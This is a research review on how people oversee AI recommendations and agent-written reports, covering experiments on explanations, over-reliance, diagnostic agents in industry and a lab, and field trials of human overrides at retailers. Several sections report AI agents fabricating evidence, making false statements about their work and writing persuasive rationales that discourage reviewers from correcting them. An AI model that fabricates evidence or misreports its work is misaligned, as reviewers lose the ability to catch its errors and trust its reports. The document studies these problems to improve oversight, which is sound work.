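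### Putting the evidence within reach

If the effort of checking matters, people should use evidence more when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people recruited online eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty, and two boxes that opened the documents it had used with one click. Participants could use the verdict or call for more research. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

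Participants named the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. But they used the documents less when the screen showed a written explanation, and returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while people who trusted it less relied on the documents. Providing the documents may therefore not catch over-reliance, since the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict are also the least likely to open them.

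Warren and colleagues contrast their design with earlier work in which an AI's answers linked to outside sources, and participants followed a link only 22% to 28% of the time. The tasks were not the same, so how easy the evidence was to reach may not fully explain the difference. Time also matters. In a pilot without a time limit, several people read the documents closely and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers added a limit of five minutes per claim and asked people to judge the AI's verdict instead of the claim. An engineer with forty recommendations to review would have to work much faster.

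*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, warns that an unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a model. Someone who reads such an explanation instead of the documents cannot discover that it is unfaithful.

### Near misses do the most harm

Some mistakes are much harder to notice than others, whatever explanation the AI gives. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the legal provision that each post broke. The AI gave correct advice for one post and made one of three kinds of mistake for another. It suggested a closely related provision (a near miss, such as incitement when the post was hate speech), a provision that was too broad, or one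 that had nothing to do with the post.

Near misses reduced accuracy the most and irrelevant provisions the least. Someone with no legal training can easily spot an irrelevant provision, but telling incitement from hate speech requires knowing the law. At the pump, a near miss might be a recommendation to replace the bearing at the wrong end of the shaft. Two agents that are each wrong 10% of the time could therefore leave very different numbers of uncaught errors if one makes absurd mistakes and the other plausible ones. As agents improve, the absurd mistakes may well disappear first, in which case reviewers' catch rates would fall even if they checked as carefully as ever.

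### Fewer productive overrides

In the summer of 2026, several business articles reported that explanations suppress "productive overrides", cases in which a person rightly rejects an AI's recommendation. The finding comes from *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and the model's written rationale.

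*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions only when they came without rationales. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially ready to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance. The newest version of the paper attributes this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", which matches the reassurance account.

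The size of the effect is less clear. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI both with and without rationales, compared with 54% among evaluators who worked alone. If that's right, the correction rate was about 25% in both AI groups, though only one group made better decisions. The rationales would have affected which recommendations people overruled more than how many they overruled. The "errors" are disagreements with four experts about which early ideas deserved a chance, and the experts could be wrong.

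An earlier account of the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), helps explain when rationales mislead. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, evaluators followed recommendations with rationales 12 percentage points more often than those without. There was no significant difference on objective criteria. A later version (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) adds that evaluators who engaged more closely with the AI's objective reasons for rejection overruled the AI more often. Both results support the verification account, since the rationales had the most influence where evaluators had the least to check them against.

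### What the averages show

Most experiments on people working with AI don't produce the kind of improvement seen on the logic questions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference on average.

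We would expect an average near zero if explanations help in some tasks and hurt in others, so it doesn't contradict the results from Siemens or the logic questions. But it does mean a company shouldn't assume that explanations will help in its own tasks. Later experiments have found much the same. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that a language model's analysis of how each fact might have contributed to a recommendation didn't significantly improve decisions, whether people saw the analysis step by step or all at once. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes similarly disappointing results when the economist Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

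### Judging before seeing the advice

Several remedies are meant to make people think before the explanation can persuade them. The simplest is to have the reviewer decide first. Spillner and colleagues summarise three experiments on this. Green and Chen (2019) found that it improved decisions, and Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people who judged first were less likely to agree with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it alongside two other ways to force people to think. The three methods reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less.

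All of these results predate today's language models, and agreeing less often is an improvement only if the AI is wrong often enough. Everyone in Spillner's own analysis made a choice before seeing the AI's advice, yet they still followed wrong advice in a third of the relevant cases and rejected right advice in about half. The longer people had spent on their first choice, the less willing they were to change it. If an agent is right nine times out of ten, this reluctance could do more harm than the over-reliance it prevents. Judging first also means that reviewers have to do the whole job before they get any help.

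Delaying the advice is a milder version. The reviewer sees the vibration data immediately and the recommendation after a pause. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) explains that withholding the recommendation forces people to engage with the decision and consider other options. But he points out that the explanation still covers only the machine's choice, so it doesn't help them with the alternatives. An engineer who wondered about the sensor during the pause would still have to investigate it without the agent. The pause also applies to correct recommendations, and at thirty seconds each, it would add more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 recommendations.

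### Showing both sides instead of a verdict

Miller proposes replacing the recommendation with evidence for and against each option. For the pump, the agent would list the evidence for and against a worn bearing and a loose sensor. Sekwenz and colleagues tested this idea in their experiment on illegal posts. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a rationale, and another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was wrong, the second group saw stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

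| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

The improvement of 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong is among the largest from any remedy here, and it was greatest for near misses. Participants also had to justify their reports in writing, but independent raters found these justifications no better than those of people who had seen one suggestion or no AI at all.

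The small drop when the AI was right could be chance (p = 0.19), but it matters a good deal if it's real. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Showing both sides would add 28 right decisions among those 100 but lose about 42 among the other 900, a net loss of 14. At these rates, the agent would have to be wrong more than about 14% of the time for showing both sides to increase the number of right decisions. If the drop is only chance, the company gains 28 right decisions for about nine extra hours of work, or 19 minutes for each one gained. That time is well spent if it avoids a four-hour bearing replacement, but not if the mistake would take five minutes to fix.

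Someone could also show the recommendation without the rationale. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests this for screening early ideas, based on the MIT Solve experiment. Leaving out the rationale adds no review time, but it would have removed the aid that worked best on the logic questions. It makes more sense where the rationale contains nothing the reader can check.

Another way to limit the extra time is to use the slower methods only for doubtful cases. Cohen and colleagues tried a related rule on their puzzle data, which accepts the AI's answer when its top option is well ahead of the next and otherwise keeps the student's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but they calculated it afterwards from existing answers and haven't tried the rule on a new group. The rule also depends on the AI being less certain when it's wrong, which was often untrue on the logic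 questions and might be untrue of the pump agent too.

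## What do engineers gain from reports written by language-model agents?

Most explanations in the experiments so far were short, such as a heatmap, a highlighted phrase or a paragraph of reasoning. An agent that investigates a fault in several steps can write a report with a diagnosis, the log entries that support it and suggested next steps. A longer report can give engineers more evidence to check, but it can also contain more prose that merely sounds convincing.

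### Investigating failed tests at Westermo

Westermo, a Swedish maker of network devices, tests its products every night. When a test fails, someone has to work out which devices took part and search their logs, along with the log of the controller that ran the test. The fault may be in the product's software, the test software or the test equipment, and the log entries that reveal it may be spread across several devices.

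*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this search. The agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, looks up the failed test, identifies the devices and retrieves logs until it has enough to write a report. Six Westermo employees, whose jobs ranged from test development to project management, rated reports on two real failures and then discussed them for about 80 minutes.

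| Part of the report | What it contains | What the employees thought |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | The most likely cause | Useful in meetings, but sometimes just repeated the error messages |
| Confidence | How sure the agent claims to be | Hard to interpret |
| Evidence | Log entries that support the cause | Among the most valuable parts |
| Reasoning steps | How the agent interpreted the evidence | Unnatural to read, and better hidden at first |
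| Next steps | Ways to confirm, investigate or fix the fault | Helped them see how the agent had interpreted the failure |
| Assumptions | Conditions the agent did not verify | Better hidden at first |
| Limitations | Information the agent lacked | Better hidden at first |

The employees at Westermo valued the evidence even when they rejected the diagnosis, because they could use it to decide which parts of the logs to read. Warren and colleagues' participants likewise found the source documents most useful. Some of the Westermo reports, though, gave the wrong time for a log entry, which made the entry hard to find. The employees asked for links that would open the log in the right place.

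The engineers had less use for the reasoning steps. "I probably cannot explain my own reasoning steps, so reading it feels slightly unnatural," one said. The suggested next steps gave them a better idea of how the agent had interpreted the failure, perhaps because a suggested action has to be specific. If the pump agent suggests measuring the bearing's temperature, an engineer can tell that it attributes the problem to wear rather than to a faulty sensor.

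Some next steps also test the diagnosis better than others. Replacing the pump's bearing would lower the vibration reading even if the real fault was a loose sensor, but tightening the sensor first would show which of the two was the cause. An engineer could therefore judge a report partly by whether its next step could prove the diagnosis wrong.

### A wrong cause is hard to forget

In discussion, the employees at Westermo worried that a plausible but wrong diagnosis would keep influencing them after they had put the report aside. One said that if the agent describes part of a log as normal, "then you might not even think about looking there." Misplaced boxes had much the same effect in Müller and colleagues' chocolate experiment. Jansson and colleagues didn't measure how often wrong diagnoses had this effect at Westermo.

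The employees saw little value in reports on simple or familiar failures, and expected them to be more useful for unfamiliar failures and less experienced colleagues. But newcomers are also less likely to notice when a proposed cause makes no sense. The employees thought people would need some experience with the reports to learn the reports' weaknesses.

A good confidence value could warn a newcomer, but Westermo would first have to calibrate it by comparing past values with what turned out to be wrong with the devices. If the agent was right in nine out of ten reports marked "high" and in half of those marked "medium", a reader would know how carefully to check each kind. Westermo's agent produced a value without this calibration, so nobody knew how often a given value accompanied a correct diagnosis.

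Running the agent several times might provide another warning. Jansson and colleagues tested two designs, one with a single agent and the other with a coordinating agent that divided the work among four specialists. They ran each design 30 times on each of two failures, producing 120 reports. Another language model then grouped reports with similar conclusions, and the researchers defined consistency as the share of reports in the largest group. For example, if 24 of 30 reports had given the same cause, consistency would have been 80%.

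The single agent was more consistent on both failures. It also took about 40 seconds per report, compared with 130 for the team, and cost about 0.75 Swedish kronor per report, roughly half as much. Westermo could run it five times on every failure for less than four kronor per failure and warn the engineer when the reports disagreed. But the study didn't test whether reports that disagree are more often wrong, and agreement wouldn't prove that they were right, because an agent that misread the same log entry in the same way every time would score 100% for consistency.

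### How far the Westermo ratings go

The employees' ratings didn't consistently favour either design. The single agent's report had the higher median rating on all six measures for the first failure, and the team's report did for the second. For usefulness, the single agent's report led by 1.5 points on the first failure and the team's led by 2 points on the second. Most participants saw no systematic difference between the two designs.

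Six people each rated the same four reports, one for each combination of two failures and two designs, so the 24 ratings on each measure cover only four texts. The agent could have written different reports on another run, so the ratings may reflect which reports the researchers happened to use.

Nobody independently established what had caused the two failures, either, so "correctness" in this study means that an employee found the diagnosis believable. The researchers also didn't time anyone investigating a failure without the agent. The 40 seconds therefore show how quickly the agent writes, but not how much time it saves an engineer. It could save up to an hour or even slow the engineer down. The study is much better evidence of what engineers want from a report than of whether reports lead them to the right cause.

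### Clear reports about worn tools

A study of milling machines collected many more ratings. A cutting tool wears down as it works, and someone has to decide when to replace it. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the machine's vibration to classify the wear as incipient, normal or severe. An ordinary classifier makes this judgement and records the predicted state, its confidence, the five most influential measurements and a recommended action. A language model then turns the record into a report.

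Three machining engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, rated reports on 100 such records on a scale of 1 to 5. For each record, they saw three versions of the report in random order, without knowing where each came from. A basic template listed the five measurements one by one. An enhanced template grouped them by whether they supported the prediction, summarised the trends and matched the urgency of the wording to the recommended action. The language model wrote the third version.

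| Average rating (1 to 5) | Basic template | Enhanced template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes clear what to do | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in deciding whether to replace the tool | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |

The engineers preferred the language model's reports on every measure, but the enhanced template achieved 59% to 77% of the model's improvement over the basic template. Most of the benefit came from arranging the facts sensibly, which a company can program without a language model. The enhanced template also produced a report in less than a hundredth of a second, while the model took ten seconds.

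We can't tell from these ratings whether the engineers would notice a wrong prediction. The engineers didn't know the tool's true condition when they gave their ratings, and the researchers didn't score their decisions against it. If a well-written report recommended replacing a good tool, an engineer could still give it 5 for clarity and 5 for confidence. The report would then have made her more confident in a mistake. The system also made few mistakes for anyone to find. Chen and colleagues encountered three wrong classifications during the evaluation, and the system had already marked all three for manual review.

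### Accurate reports of wrong predictions

Chen and colleagues checked the reports for factual errors by comparing them with the record. Of 552 reports that the language model wrote from the full record under strict instructions, 550 passed every check, and the other two were in a format the checking program couldn't read. When the model received only the predicted state and the confidence, 228 of the 349 readable reports contained claims about influential measurements or trends that it had not been given.

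A fixed record therefore seems to prevent invented evidence. At Westermo the language model chose evidence from the logs, so nobody could prepare such a record in advance. A simple program could still check that every log entry cited in a report exists and has the stated time, which would also address the employees' complaint about entries they couldn't find.

A report can match the record exactly and still be wrong about the tool. In one of the researchers' examples, the classifier predicted severe wear on a tool whose wear was normal, and all of the top measurements supported the prediction. An engineer who compared that report with the record would find no discrepancy. Her only reason to inspect the tool would be the review mark, which the report included.

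Of the ten measurements the classifier used, the three that ranked highest in the selection were average vibration readings. Chen and colleagues explain that such averages mostly reflect the sensor's offset and slow drift, and may partly indicate how long the tool has been cutting. A report could therefore correctly describe one of these averages as influential without giving the engineer any information about wear.

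This matters more when the machine gets a new tool. On a measure that penalises both missed and false classifications, the classifier scored 98% for tools it had learned from but 56% for a tool it had never seen. Chen and colleagues note that this drop doesn't affect their evaluation of the reports, and they are right, because a report only had to match the record. For the same reason, a workshop that fits a new tool can't use the reports' good ratings to decide whether to believe them.

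The review mark has the strongest evidence of catching errors. The system adds it when the classifier's confidence is below 85% or when a second classifier disagrees. In tests on the familiar tools, it marked 9 of 10 wrong predictions (90%) and 31 of 910 right ones (3%). On a second set of data, where the classifier was less accurate, it marked 24 of 25 wrong predictions (96%) and 21 of 121 right ones (17%). The catch rates are based on very few errors, but the engineers' ratings can't provide such figures.

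### Naming the cause of a failure

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, asked readers to diagnose a coding agent's failures and scored their answers. The agent tried to solve programming problems and failed in 32 of 87 runs. Ten software developers, with up to five years' experience, and ten people in non-technical jobs each studied three failures. For one they had only the raw trace, the full record of what the agent did. For another they could also ask a general-purpose language model of their choice to explain it. For the third they had a structured report with a diagram of the agent's steps, an explanation and recommended fixes.

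| | Raw trace | General model's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' score for the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers' time to understand | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Developers' confidence (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-technical participants' score for the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Non-technical participants' confidence (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

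The percentages are average scores, not the share of people who found the cause. Each person saw only one failure in each format, and Joshi doesn't describe how the answers were scored. Still, the differences are large, and participants became more accurate as they became more confident, unlike the volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment.

The structured report states the root cause, so participants could score well by repeating it. The experiment shows how well a report conveys a diagnosis, but not how readers respond to a wrong one, because Joshi included no deliberately wrong reports. The program that sorted failures by cause got 26 of the 32 right, so it would have misled readers about the cause of about one failure in five.

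Those 32 cases also show how a confidence value could become useful. The program was right in 19 of the 21 cases where its confidence was above 0.8. By subtraction, it was right in only 7 of the other 11. If these proportions held up in a larger sample, readers would know that the program was right about 90% of the time when its confidence was above 0.8, and closer to 60% of the time otherwise. The employees at Westermo lacked this information.

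The task was also easier than reviewing a recommendation, because participants knew that the agent had failed. In 18 of the 32 failures, the agent had used up its permitted attempts without making progress, a cause that a report can state in one sentence. Joshi had set the limit as low as one attempt in some runs.

The paper also contains some inconsistencies. It reports that the structured report made fixes 73% more accurate, but the ratings of the developers' fixes rose from 2.6 to 4.3 out of 5, an increase of 65%. It attributes 43.8% of the failures to poor planning in one place and counts only one such failure in another. With ten people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce gaps this wide.

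In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) tackle the same problem for teams of agents, with a tool that turns the agents' logs into a flowchart and has a language model judge each result. Eight people from the researchers' organisation used it to improve two teams of agents that the researchers had set up to do badly, one designing a webpage and the other summarising research. The participants rated the tool above raw logs combined with a commercial monitoring dashboard, and liked the flowchart most. The researchers collected only ratings, and left measuring how long people take to find an error and how accurate their corrections are for future work.

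Participants sometimes copied the judge's comments into their new instructions for the agents. One participant thought the judge's feedback was sometimes more thorough than his or her own. Copying the comments may have been a sensible use of 20 minutes, but it meant that one language model was correcting another, with a person relaying the comments, even though a company's log would show a correction by a human reviewer.

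### Who caught the errors in an X-ray laboratory

A record of the whole conversation can show where a correction started. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept such a record of three sessions at a US synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays, for *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*. Over more than 50 hours, one scientist directed a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and passed work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew the plots.

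Another language model then found 392 corrections in the transcripts. For each one, it identified who introduced the error, who first caught it and who reported the fix.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Errors the scientist introduced | 5 (6%) | 9 (6%) | 7 (5%) |
| Errors the scientist caught | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |
| Errors the scientist fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
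| Lead agent's errors that the scientist caught | 12 of 53 | 4 of 73 | 11 of 64 |
| Specialist agents' errors that the scientist caught | 3 of 24 | 8 of 64 | 15 of 57 |

Over the three sessions, the scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15%. The lead agent caught 45%, many of them its own, and the specialists caught the rest. Most corrections (59% to 68%, depending on the session) involved at least two participants. The agents also corrected the scientist, for instance when the scientist gave them the wrong data folder or a value off by a factor of ten.

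The scientist often caught errors by looking at plots. In the third session, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent had confirmed this setting. But the scientist noticed that the plotted points still fell on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent found and corrected the mistake in the code. A written report from the lead agent would have described the setting correctly and missed the fault. Like the evidence section at Westermo, the plot gave a person something to compare with the agent's claim.

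Someone who can spot an error but can't fix it may not improve a decision, as in the earlier arithmetic for reviewer A. Here the agents did almost all the fixing, so the scientist needed to recognise that the points were in the wrong place but didn't need to find the faulty line of code. Between 32% and 41% of the corrections needed no fix, usually because the error was only a wrong statement about a result or a setting.

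The figures in the last two rows cover only the errors that somebody caught, so they are not catch rates. In the first session, the scientist caught 12 of the lead agent's 53 known errors, or 23%. If the lead agent made another 50 errors that nobody noticed, the scientist caught only 12% of the total. The same bias arises when a company investigates only its reviewers' corrections.

The scientist's share of corrections also depends on how well the agents check each other. In the second session it fell to 9%, while the specialists caught more than half of the errors. Luthra and colleagues suggest that this may be because the lead agent could hold less text in its working memory and so made many false statements about the specialists' programs, which the specialists corrected. The scientist may have been just as alert as before. A simple count also gives a typing error the same weight as a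 bias that sends the instrument to the wrong part of the sample.

A language model did the tracing, so some of the attributions will be wrong. A human annotator checked 21 of the corrections from start to finish and agreed completely with the tracing of 18. With only one scientist, there is no way to tell how much of the pattern is specific to that person.

### What a reviewer has to detect

Jansson and colleagues recommend presenting a diagnosis as a hypothesis that the engineer can check. The errors she should look for depend on how agents go wrong. To study this, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, had six language models diagnose simulated failures in two cloud software systems. They ran 48,000 diagnoses and listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure. GPT-5 then looked for these in 3,073 of the runs and found about five in each.

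The table applies six of them to the pump.

| Reasoning failure | What it might look like | Where an engineer could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | The agent cites a bearing inspection that never happened | The maintenance log |
| Wrong order of events | It attributes the vibration to a temperature rise that came later | The times of the readings |
| Mistaking the symptom's location for its source | It suspects the bearing because the sensor there shows the vibration | The pump |
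| Arbitrary choice of evidence | It cites the vibration and leaves out a steady motor current | The data missing from the report |
| Settling on one cause too early | It never considers the sensor mount | The record of steps |
| Failing to revise a belief | It finds that a second sensor is steady, but keeps its diagnosis | The record of steps |

Links to the logs would help an engineer with the first two failures but much less with the last three, because every entry the agent cites may be genuine. Those three and a fourth, repeating the same reasoning without making progress, were the failures most clearly associated with wrong answers. For each of the four, correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common when the failure was present. This is only an association, since a difficult case could cause both the poor reasoning and the wrong answer.

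The Westermo employees wanted to hide the reasoning steps, where an engineer might check whether the agent had missed a possible cause. Showing these steps more prominently might not solve this, because the agent writes them too, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. The record of what the agent looked up is more dependable. A program could use it to list the devices in the test whose logs the agent never opened. An engineer could read this list in a few seconds and see which devices she might otherwise overlook because the diagnosis seemed plausible.

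The failure rates in this experiment probably don't apply to the agents that companies now use. Riddell and colleagues chose models that a company could run on its own computers, which are smaller and older than today's leading models. The best of them included the right component and type of fault among its three suggestions 36% of the time in one system and 9% in the other, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. Two of the researchers checked GPT-5's labels on 30 runs and found them reliable, but the list of failures came from a close reading of 170 runs and could miss rarer ones.

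A stronger model will probably fabricate less evidence and get fewer dates wrong. Mistaking where a symptom appears for its source may be harder to eliminate, because the data sometimes lack the fact needed to identify the source. No log at the plant records that the sensor's bolt has worked loose, so even an agent that reasoned perfectly could only list a loose mount as a possibility and ask someone to check it.

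## When people at work overrule or edit what an AI system proposes, are they right?

An engineer who knows that painters removed the pump's sensor last week has good reason to overrule an AI agent that lacks that information. But people at work also overrule AI systems out of habit, overconfidence or loyalty to someone who wants a different answer. Two retailers have tested what happens when they ignore such corrections. At one, the corrections had lowered profit overall, and at the other they made no clear difference on average. At both companies, however, some kinds of correction were very valuable.

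Most of the evidence comes from forecasting and pricing tools that companies used before 2025. It is better evidence of how people treat a computer's recommendations than of how good today's agents are.

### Second-guessing a simple calculation

Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment on these decisions. For half of the decisions, the allocators saw recommendations based on a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, which they could easily understand. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used patterns in 16 weeks of sales, promotions and holidays. This model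 was much harder to interpret.

The allocators accepted the machine-learning model's advice more often than the simple average's. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that overruling the simple average led shops to run out of stock more often, sell fewer items and take in less revenue in situations where the two models performed about equally well.

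The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. When a recommendation from the simple average looked odd, allocators made up a story about what had gone wrong with the calculation and corrected for it. An allocator might see that a shop's average had dropped, blame a rainy weekend, and send more bags than the algorithm advised. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators believed they understood the process better than they did. They couldn't troubleshoot the machine-learning model this way. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, which reassured them.

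Interpretability may not explain the whole difference, since the models also used different data and the colleagues' involvement made one of them more credible. The simple average ignored promotions, so an allocator who knew about a coming sale had a good reason to overrule it. The lower revenue suggests such corrections didn't make up for the bad ones. But the comparison doesn't give a catch rate or a false correction rate for either model, and some of the machine-learning advice allocators accepted may have been wrong.

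In the experiment on New York apartment prices, people who could see how a formula worked corrected too few of its large mistakes. People at Tapestry who could see the calculation seem to have corrected too much. Seeing the calculation didn't help people tell good advice from bad in either case.

### Ignoring overrides at random

An allocator who sends 20 bags instead of the recommended 12 never finds out what would have happened with 12. But a company can learn how its employees' corrections affect results on average by ignoring some of them at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes how a car-parts retailer did this.

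The retailer's algorithm flagged products that sold too slowly to justify their shelf space. The buyers who stocked the stores rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. In the experiment, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions at some stores and ignored them at others chosen at random. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products. It had to be long because stock in this business turns over only about once a year.

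Auto parts stores that followed the buyers' overrides were 5.77% less profitable than stores that followed the algorithm. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers can ask their suppliers about it. Dealers order replacement parts from the manufacturers while a car is under warranty, so the manufacturers know how well a part is selling before an independent retailer has any records of it.

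The losses on older products outweighed these gains because most car parts are older products. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) later ran another experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could override the information that goes into a forecast. Their web appendix lists 17,476 products, of which 521 (3%) were in the growth stage. If growth products had also earned 3% of the profit in the earlier trial, letting buyers override the algorithm only for those products would have raised total profit by about 0.7%.

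The earlier trial measured the value of the buyers' corrections, but it couldn't measure the share of bad recommendations they caught. When a buyer agreed to remove a product, both groups of stores removed it, so the comparison couldn't show whether the buyer should have objected.

### A record that covers accepted recommendations too

Another study of a car-parts retailer evaluated both the recommendations that managers overrode and those they left alone. The accounting researchers who ran it describe the results in the FM magazine article *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. A model recommended which parts to stock at each of thousands of locations, and a handful of managers could override it.

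For one product category, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. In 38% of all cases they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they left it alone when they might have improved on it. They made the right decision in the other 53%, which by subtraction includes about 10% where they overrode the model and 43% where they left it alone. The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding.

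| | Managers left it alone | Managers overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 43% | 38% |
| Wrong recommendation | 10% | 10% |

These figures imply that the model's error rate was about 20%. The managers overruled about 50% of its wrong recommendations (their catch rate) and about 47% of its right ones (their false correction rate). The model alone would have been right about 80% of the time, and someone who overrode 48% of its recommendations at random would have been right about 51% of the time.

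These estimates are rough. Some overrides that the researchers judged harmful may have made a wrong recommendation worse, in which case the model made more errors than the table indicates. The researchers also view the managers more favourably. They found that overrides added value for new products and for parts with volatile demand, where past sales are less useful to the model.

But the managers overrode recommendations for those parts only slightly more often. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new product than for a five-year-old one, so if managers overrode 48% of recommendations for the older product, they would override about 50% for the new one. They could have improved their results considerably by accepting the model's recommendations for familiar parts, even without getting better at spotting its errors.

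### Predicting which overrides will help

Zalando, a large online fashion retailer in Europe, has tried to identify good overrides in advance. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a larger one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers had done so for about 7% of daily prices during the study period.

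The researchers, three of whom worked at Zalando, ran two trials in which the company blocked the managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of products. They ranked the discounts by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's. To limit the risk, the first trial covered only the lowest-ranked half of the discounts. It lasted 15 days and included almost 33,000 products in 12 countries. The second trial blocked all managers' discounts on the chosen products for 13 days and included about 650,000 products in eight countries.

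The table shows what happened to the products that managers had wanted to discount.

| Discounts that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, lower-ranked half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second trial, all | −39% | −38% | −13% |
| Second trial, lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% |
| Second trial, higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

In the second trial, only the profit change for the higher-ranked half of the discounts was statistically significant. Blocking those discounts cut profit by 32%, so the managers had been earning almost 50% more than the algorithm would have earned alone. A company that looked only at the average for all discounts would have missed this.

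Huelden and colleagues think the good discounts reflect what managers know about fashion trends. The algorithm also has built-in limits, such as how far it may change a price in one week, and a manager who is confident about a trend can go further. The managers' main weakness was setting the same discount in every country. A coat that needs a discount in one country may be selling well at full price in another, and the algorithm can price it separately for each.

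Blocking the lower-ranked discounts raised profit in both trials, but by 237% in the first and only 11% in the second. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second result wasn't significant because the trial had too little data on these products. A lack of data can't explain the whole gap between the trials, since the 95% confidence interval in the second runs from roughly −9% to +30%. The trials took place at different times and in different sets of countries. The first percentage is also large partly because profit at the managers' prices was small compared with the change. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount, since a shop may have to sell the leftover coats more cheaply later.

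As at the car-parts retailer, blocking overrides didn't test the prices that managers had left unchanged. Zalando could use its ranking to question a manager's doubtful discount, but not to find an algorithmic price that a manager should have changed.

### Old habits at Zara

People may also overrule a system because its goal differs from the one they are used to. The fashion chain Zara gave its country managers a tool that recommended clearance prices each week. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But as Zara introduced it in more countries, managers often ignored it.

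*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed Zara's records from 2010 to 2013. In the winter sales of 2010, managers changed 39.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 53.6% in countries where franchisees ran them.

Before they had the tool, managers usually cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The tool was built to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Suppose a store has 100 coats and could sell 80 of them at €50 or all of them at €35. The higher price brings in €4,000 and the lower one €3,500, but a manager following the old rule would choose €35 to sell every coat.

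The records suggest managers kept following that rule. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to change the recommendation for each extra week the stock would last. Their pay depended on revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to clear the stock at any price.

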